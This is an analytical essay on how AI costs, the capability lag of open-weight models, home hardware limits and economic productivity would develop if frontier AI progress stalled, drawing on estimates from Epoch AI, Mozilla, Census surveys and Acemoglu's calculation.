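The figures for better methods are less precise than their similarity suggests. The 90% interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5× to 6.8×. The table also covers only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. When all open-weight models are included, the estimated contribution of better methods on GPQA Diamond disappears.

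### Three times a year, or sixty?

Estimates often put the improvement in methods at about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three: Epoch AI's finding that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and the threefold figure from Gundlach and colleagues. These estimates agree less closely than they seem to, because the first is about training a model and the last about running one.

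A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, got a much higher number. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute any model had needed to reach each of a series of score levels on an index of ten benchmarks. Between 2023 and 2025, this minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median level. An average that gives more weight to the levels with better data is about 60-fold a year.

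Much of the difference comes from what the estimates count. The older threefold figure covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023. The MIRI researcher also counts improvements in later training and models that learned from a stronger one. This definition is more useful for studying how existing abilities spread, because a developer catching up can use every available shortcut. However, one shortcut, letting models think for longer, lowers the cost of training partly by raising the cost of each answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the older Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it was more expensive to use because it wrote many more tokens.

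The method is also fragile, with yearly rates for individual levels ranging from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. In the most extreme case, xAI's Grok 3 reached a level first with an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated fraction of that, although little had been invented in between. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suspected that Grok 3 and one other outlier accounted for the whole result, but withdrew the objection when a rerun without them still gave 16-fold and 44-fold. He still thinks the rates are too high, partly because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks, but he agrees that threefold is too low.

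The two also made predictions for the year to September 2026. The MIRI researcher expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Shah's forecast implied about 13-fold. Their forecasts for the same quantity were therefore much closer than their argument suggests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range of several times a year to possibly ten or more, which could include both forecasts, and warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold.

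It isn't clear how much of this progress comes from distillation. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI excluded models they knew to be distilled, and got similar results when they included them. That suggests distillation isn't the main cause, but many developers don't disclose whether they used it, so both samples probably contain distilled models. A commenter on the MIRI researcher's post adds that a distilled model is cheap only because someone has already paid to train the model it learned from. If so, a fast rate of catch-up is weak evidence of how cheaply anyone could reach the same level without the frontier model.

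### Prices per token and per task

Developers usually quote prices per token, but users care about the cost of getting something done. Suppose a task takes 100,000 tokens at $10 per million, for a cost of $1. A year later, tokens cost a tenth as much, but a new model thinks for longer and uses 500,000 of them:

$$\frac{\$1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 500{,}000 = \$0.50$$

The token price has fallen by 90%, but the cost of the task has fallen by only 50% because the model used five times as many tokens. If it had used ten times as many, the user would have saved nothing.

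An agent's set-up can matter just as much. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) gives the cost of data-analysis tasks at 6 October list prices. When GPT-5.5 had to condense its working memory as it went, it kept rechecking its work, and the cost per task rose from $0.34 to $2.67. With the basic set-up, a task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with GLM, an open-weight model. That is about a 150-fold gap, though the two don't necessarily do the work equally well.

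Published estimates of how fast prices fall disagree partly because they follow different prices.

| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to early 2025 | Price per token at a fixed score | 9× to 900× |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2026 | Cost per question at a fixed score | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5× to 10× |
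| *The Price of Intelligence*, 2025 to mid-2026 | List price per token at equal capability, across the market | 1.7× |

The range in the first row comes from three levels of performance, with rates of 9, 40 and 900 times a year. The per-question estimate comes from a report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that Epoch AI published in September 2026. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, including the cost of every token it used. For example, Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report, says that OpenAI's o3 answered about 81% of GPQA Diamond's questions correctly at $0.30 each, and that within 18 months GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at $0.0004 each.

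The price of a capability falls fastest when it is new. Emberson and Roodman found that the price of achieving a given score falls by 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches it, but by 32% a quarter two years later. Sustained for a year, those rates would cut the price about 75-fold and 5-fold. They suggest, without having tested it, that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until others catch up. In that case, the cost of producing the answers needn't fall as fast as their price, as the Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out.

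In *The Price of Intelligence*, Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute tracks prices across the whole market, not just the best deals. His monthly estimates show the price of a model of equal capability falling about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Prices for individual models fell only about 7% a year. The rest of the decline came from new models that offered more for a similar price, such as GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini. Half of the total decline occurred in two months of 2025, and Zhu finds no decline from January to July 2026.

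Zhu's data can't show whether completed tasks became cheaper, because he has only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and applies it to all earlier months. In November, he withdrew a result on the cost per task that he had published in August. His task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest options, so they don't contradict the 13-fold estimate. A user who always switches to the cheapest adequate model may well see prices fall that fast, while one who stays with the same model saves very little.

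The best available performance has meanwhile become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the record-setting model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Ord's analysis suggested that this cost burden would last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of any given capability falls quickly once a model has reached it. Both can be right as long as better models keep appearing. In a plateau, no costlier model would replace the best one, so its price would have time to fall.

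### What would keep getting cheaper in a stall?

Some of the ways AI gets cheaper could continue for longer than others. Better chips would probably keep arriving, unless investors lost interest and stopped funding them. Quantisation has a hard limit, because a parameter that already takes 4 bits can shrink at most another fourfold. Competition can bring prices down to the cost of providing the service, but not much below that for long. Distillation could continue for years, as developers worked out how to fit the best model's abilities into smaller ones. But a smaller model that only imitates the best one stays close to its level, and the best one would no longer be improving.

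Better methods are the hardest to predict. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarises experiments by an MIT group, attributes most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency to innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If compute stopped growing, gains from these innovations might largely stop, and smaller models would benefit less from them. Most of the other innovations the group tested brought less than a tenfold gain altogether, or under 26% a year over ten years. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* draws a similar distinction, crediting the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale and multi-query attention with no gain in training. But multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs while it answers, so a method can make existing abilities cheaper without advancing the frontier.

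The table shows the cost over time of a task that costs $10 when the frontier stalls. The slowest case combines the 26% figure with chips that become 30% cheaper each year. The middle case uses Emberson and Roodman's rate for capabilities that are two years old, and the fastest uses their overall average.

| Yearly fall in cost | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | $5.56 | $1.71 | $0.53 |
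| 4.7× | $2.14 | $0.10 | $0.004 |
| 13× | $0.77 | $0.005 | $0.00003 |

The 13-fold average is unlikely to last through a plateau, because it includes the steep early price falls of newly emerged capabilities, and a stalled frontier would produce no more of them. The price of the best model's abilities would probably fall quickly for the first year or two, then slow toward the middle rate of decline. Even that rate may be too fast for a long stall, because it comes from years in which cheap models could learn from steadily improving frontier models.

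How fast costs fall also depends on why progress stalled. If larger training runs had become unaffordable while methods kept improving, researchers could focus on efficiency, and costs might fall faster than in the middle row. If good ideas had also run out, the decline would be closer to the slowest row, and a $10 task would still cost more than $1 three years later.

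## Would open-weight models catch up with a stalled frontier?

A closed model can become very cheap while remaining under its developer's control. Open-weight models, which other people can run on their own computers, usually reach similar capabilities three to ten months later. At that pace they would catch up with a stalled frontier in less than a year, as long as somebody kept funding and releasing them. Models small enough for home computers would take longer, and may never hold all the knowledge stored in the largest models.

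### Measurements of the lag

The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag on its capabilities index at four months, slightly longer than it had estimated the previous October. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, to estimate the lag. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, that index is an item-response estimate, the same principle Epoch AI's index uses. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from METR's time horizons.

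The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports figures on hacking skills from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later result.

| What the lag refers to | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, Epoch AI | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| ECI, Epoch AI | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
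| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Hacking tests, AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| METR's time horizons, Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos, Epoch AI | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Hacking index, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Progress Index, Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because the lag is measured on different days. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Measuring only on release days therefore gives a short lag. If a new open-weight leader arrived every 90 days, always 64 days behind, the lag averaged over all days would be 109 days, or 3.6 months.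 Epoch averages over all days, and its estimate of four months is close to that.

Epoch also defines catching up generously. It repeatedly resamples the benchmark scores and recalculates the index. If the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch counts it as level, even if it is probably worse. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open-weight models in May, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi K2.6 was more than six months behind by the strict rule.

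### Public and private tests

The figures for public and private benchmarks come from a simpler method. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when the first closed model crosses a threshold to when the first open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

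Each lag is dated by the open model's release. Dating it by the closed model's release would bias the recent figures downwards, because when a closed model has only recently crossed a threshold, the lag can be measured only if an open model followed quickly. If an important model was never tested on a benchmark, somebody also has to judge whether it would have crossed the threshold first.

Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 crossings, the lag was nearly twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, as on public ones. The most likely explanation is that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public tests or fail to remove test questions from their training data. Epoch AI gives the same reason why its own four-month estimate of the lag may be too short.

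Two other effects could exaggerate the private figure. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up can lower a model's score. Some closed developers have also had access to questions from benchmarks that count as private, which may have raised their models' scores. Even so, the private figure is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work, where a model can't benefit from having practised the test.

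Artificial Analysis has been moving its main Intelligence Index towards private tests. In September, it dropped GPQA Diamond, which models had saturated, and gave more weight to private questions "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for version 5.0.1. Two of them, a simulation of office projects lasting several weeks and a set of business workflows, use private tasks and make up a fifth of the score.

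On an older version of the index, Mozilla found the best open-weight model only three points behind the closed leader on 1 September. If open models do worse on private tests, that gap should widen on the new version. But a wider gap wouldn't prove that open models had been tuned too closely to the old tests, since the new tasks are also harder and closer to real office work.

### Is the lag growing?

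Studies differ even on whether the lag is shrinking or growing. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks the Intelligence Index, shows it falling from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since.

Much of the disagreement comes from which model a trend starts with. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, when it was almost ten months behind. R1, which added reasoning training, followed less than a month later and was only 130 days behind by Raschka's count. The lag shrinks if the trend starts with V3 but can easily grow if it starts with R1. It can also change abruptly, since one new training method removed about half of it in four weeks.

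AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and says that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps it had seen. Epoch's later estimate is longer, which may partly reflect those jumps. It places GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models. Six to seven months before October is March or April, so GLM-5.3 may not yet have matched Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

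A lag in months also leaves out how much the user is willing to spend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* covers a Lyptus Research study that put open models 5.7 months behind the frontier in hacking. In the study, time horizons (the length of task a model can manage) have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could manage tasks about half as long as frontier models could. But giving GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million raised its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If open models gain as much from extra tokens, a user could make up the whole lag by letting a cheap model work for longer.

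### How large is the gap?

The lag in time and the gap in capability are two views of the same thing. Let $F(t)$ be the frontier's score at time $t$, $g$ its yearly growth and $L$ the lag in years. Today's best open model matches the frontier of $L$ years ago, so

$$\text{gap} = F(t) - F(t-L) \approx gL$$

The ECI record has grown by 14 points a year, so a four-month lag implies a gap of 4.7 points. Epoch measured a larger gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11.

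The generous definition of catching up explains most of the mismatch. Counting a near miss as catching up shortens the lag but doesn't change the gap in points, which Epoch calculates by subtracting one score from the other. With the six-month lag from the strict definition, the formula gives 7 points, the bottom of Epoch's interval. The remaining one-point difference is unsurprising, since the formula assumes steady growth and the frontier moves in jumps.

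By 1 September the gap had narrowed to 5 points, according to Mozilla. That summer resembled a brief stall. Claude Fable 5 raised the record by about three points in June, and the record then didn't change until September. Open-weight models kept improving, and in less than three months they more than made up for Fable 5's jump. This is only one summer and a few releases, so it is weak evidence of how reliably open models catch up.

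These gaps are modest in terms of task length. When Epoch AI launched the index, it said that about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a 5-point gap means the best closed model can handle tasks twice as long as the best open one can, and an 8-point gap means tasks three times as long.

Mozilla gets a smaller ratio from METR's data. With a lag of 4.4 months and closed horizons that double every 5.5 months, the ratio is

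$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, and the open equivalent would be about 7 hours. METR's figure is the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success, so Mozilla goes too far in concluding that either kind of model "does the job" on tasks under eight hours.

Mozilla also estimates that open models' horizons double every 3.9 months, faster than those of closed models. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and the two rates are too uncertain to support that forecast.

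### If the frontier stopped

If closed models stopped improving and open models continued to trail them by the usual lag, open models would catch up once that much time had passed. With a four-month lag, an open model released four months after the stall would match the frontier at the time of the stall, which would still be the current frontier.

The harder question is whether open models would keep their pace. The time they need is the gap divided by their own speed.

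| Open models' progress | To close a 5-point gap | To close an 8-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year, the frontier's recent pace | 4 months | 7 months |
| 7 points a year | 9 months | 14 months |
| 3.5 points a year | 17 months | 27 months |

Open-weight models caught up with the frontier during a similar period, the flat year after GPT-4. By Epoch AI's count, it took about 14 months for an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V2, to match GPT-4. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, closing the gap. The gap reopened that September, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

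SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* reports a similar pattern on different benchmarks, where DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. It says the frontier had hardly risen because OpenAI was making GPT-4 cheaper and faster instead of smarter. OpenAI was also working on reasoning at the time, so this was more a pause in releases than a real stall, in which no better frontier model would arrive to reopen the gap.

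### What open developers would need

A lack of compute would probably not stop open-weight models from catching up. Kimi K2.5 was trained with $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, according to Epoch's data, less than a tenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. It came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the ECI, compared with GPT-5's 150. If the frontier stalled because the largest training runs had become unaffordable, open developers could still increase their training compute substantially before they reached the same limit.

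A stall caused by a loss of investment would be worse for open-weight developers. A company that gives away its weights has less to sell, so its backers might be the first to leave. Progress could then slow to the rates in the lower rows of the table, and catching up would take one or two years instead of a few months.

Open developers have also learned from closed models through distillation. If the frontier stalled, the same closed model would stay the best available for years, giving open developers more time to collect its answers. But the model's owner can block suspicious accounts, hide the model's reasoning or keep its strongest model private. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Open-weight models might then catch up with the best publicly available models while stronger systems remained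 private.

For open models to catch up, a developer must also be willing to release the weights of a capable model. Alibaba, which has released many open Qwen models, offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service. Meta did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026, after years of releasing Llama's weights. By contrast, Mozilla reports that a major American developer returned to open weights during the summer, and that the US government considered a ban but decided against it. Amazon then released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December.

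Most of the strongest open models come from China, so how far open models lag behind the frontier depends heavily on Chinese companies' plans. On 3 December, by Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier. Without Chinese models, the lag would have been about six months, almost twice the actual lag.

A stall would strengthen the incentives both to keep models closed and to publish them. While the frontier keeps moving, a model loses much of its value within months, so its developer gives up little by publishing it. Once the frontier has stopped, a model that matches it could earn money for years, which is a good reason to keep it closed. But a company with little hope of selling its own model might publish it to undercut its rivals, and one such release would be enough to close the gap for everyone.

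Even then, the gap wouldn't close in every skill at once. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 led the closed models at designing websites, but Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead in professional office work. By the standard Elo formula, judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. The difference was larger on a test of finding several facts hidden in a million tokens of text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. An open model could match closed models on a general index and still be a poor substitute for them in jobs that involve very long documents.

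### What fits on a home computer

Being free to download a model is of little use at home if the computer can't hold it. The memory needed for the weights is

$$\text{bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

The table uses 4 bits per parameter and compares the result with Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 GB of memory.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | RTX 5090 cards |
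|---|---|---|---|
| Typical model for home use | 32 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 11 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |

Real files can be somewhat larger than the formula predicts. The programmer Simon Willison found that Kimi K2 took up 1.03 TB, about what the formula gives at 8 bits, but that its 4-bit successor, K2 Thinking, took up 594 GB instead of 500 GB. Developers usually store some parts of a model at higher precision, which would account for the difference.

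Running a model also takes memory beyond what its weights occupy. In August 2025, Epoch AI calculated that a single RTX 5090 could run a model with at most about 40 billion parameters in a conversation of about 8,000 tokens. The weights would take up roughly 20 of the card's 30 GiB (a slightly larger unit than the GB). Another 6.6 GiB would go to the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far, and 2 GiB to other software. At 20,000 tokens, a length that reasoning models often reach, the cache grows to 15 GiB and the largest model that fits shrinks to about 25 billion parameters. Software can compress the cache, but long tasks remain especially difficult for home computers.

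Within these limits, Epoch found that the best models that can run on one gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The lag was about seven months on GPQA Diamond and 12 months on LMArena's user votes. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after o1 scored 75%. The longer lag on LMArena fits Epoch's warning that developers of small models often optimise them for particular benchmarks.

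That result is more than a year old, and later evidence doesn't suggest that home models have caught up much. Epoch's data from May 2026 include Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a sparse model with 35 billion parameters, which would just fit on the same card. It scored 144.9 on the ECI in February 2026, at least ten months behind o3, which had scored 147.3 in April 2025. Epoch tested Qwen through Alibaba's service, where it may perform better than a 4-bit copy at home.

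In September, Mozilla found that the best model for a single graphics processor was 23 points below the leader on the Intelligence Index, while the best for one server was 10 points below. A year earlier, the best model for a gaming card had trailed GPT-5 by 16 points. The 23-point and 16-point gaps come from different versions of the index, so they don't prove that models for home hardware have fallen further behind.

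### How far can a model shrink?

Using fewer bits per parameter won't make the largest models small enough to run at home. At 2 bits, Kimi K3 would still need 700 GB of memory, and even at 1 bit it would fill the memory of 11 gaming cards. A home version would need about 70 times fewer parameters, and somebody would have to train it to do almost the same things as the full model.

Google's open-weight Gemma 2 27B is one encouraging precedent. It came out a year after the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and slightly outscored it on both GPQA Diamond (36% to 31%) and LMArena (1,286 to 1,275), with 67 times fewer parameters, based on outside estimates of about 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. But GPT-4's 31% on GPQA Diamond was not far above guessing, so it was easy to beat. Shrinking a model that plans and carries out a week of work may be much harder than shrinking one that answers single questions.

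Results from the smallest R1 distillation suggested that shrinking a model harms its reasoning less than its knowledge. Epoch's data on small models are more mixed. The table also includes MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Model | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Not published | 60% | 77% |
| R1 distillation on Qwen3 (May 2025) | 8 billion | 61% | 74% |
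| Tencent's Hunyuan 7B (August 2025) | 7.5 billion | 60% | 58% |
| Tencent's Hunyuan 4B (August 2025) | 4 billion | 61% | 52% |

All three small models matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond. Tencent's two fell far behind on the broader test, which fits that pattern. But the R1 distillation is barely larger than Hunyuan 7B and lost only three points. So training must matter as well as size, unless the difference comes from the tests, since Epoch took its scores from several sources.

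Storage still sets an absolute limit. A 16 GB file can't contain more than 16 GB of information, and Kimi K3's weights take up almost 90 times as much space at the same precision. It is unknown how much of that space holds anything a user would miss. A small model can also look up facts such as a date or a chemical formula on the internet or in a local database. This helps less when the model doesn't know enough about a subject to search for the right thing, and whatever it finds takes up space in the cache.

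Better hardware will help slowly. At Epoch's 2025 price of just under $2,500 per card, 44 cards would cost about $110,000, not including the machines needed to connect them. If memory became 30% more cost-effective each year, as AI chips have, the same amount of memory would take more than 14 years to fall to today's price of a single card. A university or medium-sized company could afford the 44 cards now, and anyone can rent them by the hour.

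If progress stalled, organisations with a server could have an open-weight model at the frontier's level within months of the gap closing. Households would have to wait for a model small enough to run at home. If home models still lagged by about a year, they would match the stalled frontier on most benchmarks about a year after progress stopped, but they would fall short most on obscure knowledge and long tasks.

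## What would a stall do to the economy?

If frontier AI stopped improving tomorrow, most businesses would hardly notice at first. Only about a quarter of US businesses report any recent use of AI, and many of these are still working out what to do with it. They could keep finding uses for today's models for years. AI developers would have a much harder time, because their investors are counting on better models.

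### Why the gains come late

The economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric power in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that microelectronics had done so little for measured productivity. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts from his work that in 1900, twenty years after the light bulb was patented, only 3% of homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive.

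Factory owners had good reasons to wait, since their buildings were designed around steam or water power, with heavy shafts and belts to drive the machines, and it didn't pay to scrap a plant that still worked. Many firms added electric motors to the old system, with each motor turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace the large gains to the later practice of giving every machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through it faster, and one department could shut down for changes without stopping the rest.

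Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, total factor productivity (TFP, or output relative to the labour and capital used) grew by more than 5% a year in American manufacturing, after about three decades of growth below 1%. TFP growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few fast-growing industries can't explain the surge.

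Electricity also got much cheaper after 1914, which if anything strengthens the comparison with a stall, since existing AI capabilities would keep getting cheaper too. A bigger problem for the comparison is that David and Wright don't credit electricity alone. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages had risen 50–70% faster than prices in a decade, and investment conditions were favourable, so employers had several reasons to reorganise at once. The 1920s show that a technology's largest gains can come decades after its invention, but not that AI's will.

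Part of the delay may also be a problem of measurement. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that national accounts mostly miss investments such as training and new ways of working. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce $10 million a year. The firm moves five of them to redesigning the work around AI, and output drops to $9.5 million. Measured productivity falls by 5%, although the redesign is a valuable investment. A year later all 100 are back at their usual jobs and produce $11 million. Measured productivity jumps by 16%, but the real improvement over the starting point is 10%. The statistics understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later, which gives the curve its J shape.

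Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that counting such investments related to computer hardware and software puts American TFP 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. If firms are now making similar investments in AI, official productivity growth could rise after AI capabilities have stalled. A stall might encourage more of this investment, because firms would not have to worry that next year's model would make a costly redesign obsolete. But people can also use the J-curve to excuse any disappointment, since hidden investment and waste look the same in the early figures.

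### Use and results so far

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, reports that the share answering yes rose from 4.6% in early 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, including customer service. With the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the Census series reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

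The question changed again in October, when an executive order required the Census Bureau to call AI "Super Intelligence". Willison (2026) worried in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the new name might confuse people. The change seems to have made little difference, since the share was 25% by the start of November.

The share of firms that use AI understates the share of people who work at one, because large firms are more likely to use it. In Willison's averages, 41% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21–24% of those with fewer than 50. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by number of employees. Firms expected the 18% to reach 22% within six months, and it was 21.8% in late July.

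Adoption could continue for years after a stall if use follows a logistic curve towards 100% of firms. On such a curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant percentage rate. That ratio rose from 0.21 to 0.33 in under eleven months, or about 65% a year. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by the end of 2028 and 80% by late 2031. Going from 50% to 80% would take less than three years, compared with ten for electric power. However, the 100% ceiling is a guess, and the two technologies are measured differently. The Census counts a firm as a user if it used AI for anything at all in the past two weeks, whereas the electricity figures measure how much of the work electric motors did.

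Most firms cannot yet point to profits from AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 80% of respondents to McKinsey's global survey said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as the year before. Over the same year, the share of large companies scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. People tend to overrate their own productivity, and few companies can isolate AI's effect on their profit. But both problems also existed in 2025, so they don't explain why the profit figure hasn't moved.

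Similarly, code per engineer at Anthropic has risen far more than the pace of research. One likely reason is that other steps delay the finished product. If a report takes two days to write and eight to get through review, halving the writing time shortens the whole process by only 10%.

Executives are even more pessimistic. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of almost 6,000 executives, 69% said their firm used AI and 89% reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, according to Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* (2026). Those three years began before agents could do much, so the answers are a poor guide to what current models could achieve.

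About 6% of respondents to McKinsey's survey credit AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and call its effect significant. These organisations are more likely than others to redesign whole workflows rather than add AI to existing ones. The difference looks much like that between factories that gave each machine its own electric motor and those that attached one to the old drive shaft. But this is a correlation, and well-run companies may be better at both redesign and profit.

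### Acemoglu's calculation

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated what AI would add to productivity in ten years. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that small savings in one part of the economy raise total productivity in proportion to that part's size:

$$\text{gain in TFP} \approx s \times c$$

Here $s$ is the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI affects, and $c$ is the average cost saving on those tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out where $s$ comes from. About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, and Acemoglu counts only 23% of these, the part that firms could profitably automate, which leaves 4.6%. An early version of his paper arrived at a total gain of 0.71%, so the average saving must have been about 15.4%:

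$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.154 \approx 0.0071$$

That is 0.07% a year, which in a $33 trillion economy would be worth about $230 billion a year by the end of the decade. He then lowered the ten-year total to under 0.55%, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn and grade, and much of the remaining work is harder to learn and grade.

He took the exposure and savings from existing studies and didn't project better models, so his result is close to a forecast for a stall. The table varies his inputs, and its last column shows how many fewer hours of work the same output would need if wages made up 60% of costs and the whole saving came from wages.

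| Assumption | Share of GDP | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years | Fewer hours for the same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's early version | 4.6% | 15.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Twice the saving | 4.6% | 30.8% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| All exposed tasks | 20% | 15.4% | 3.1% | 5% |
| All exposed tasks, twice the saving | 20% | 30.8% | 6.2% | 10% |
| Twice the exposure, half the cost | 40% | 50% | 20% | 33% |

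The formula is a simple product, so doubling any input doubles the result. What matters is how far each could plausibly move, and the 23% has the most room. Dropping that one filter raises the gain more than fourfold, whereas a fourfold increase in the saving would mean cutting the cost of the affected tasks by more than 60%. (In the last row the changes are no longer small. An exact calculation, with each task's weight held fixed, gives 25% instead of 20%.)

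During a stall, falling prices could make more tasks worth automating. A task that isn't worth automating when the model costs $10 may well be worth it at $1, and prices could fall that far within a couple of years. How much this matters depends on what is holding firms back. Only about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had constrained their use of AI. For the others, the expensive part may be connecting the model to their systems and checking its work, and cheaper tokens don't help much with either.

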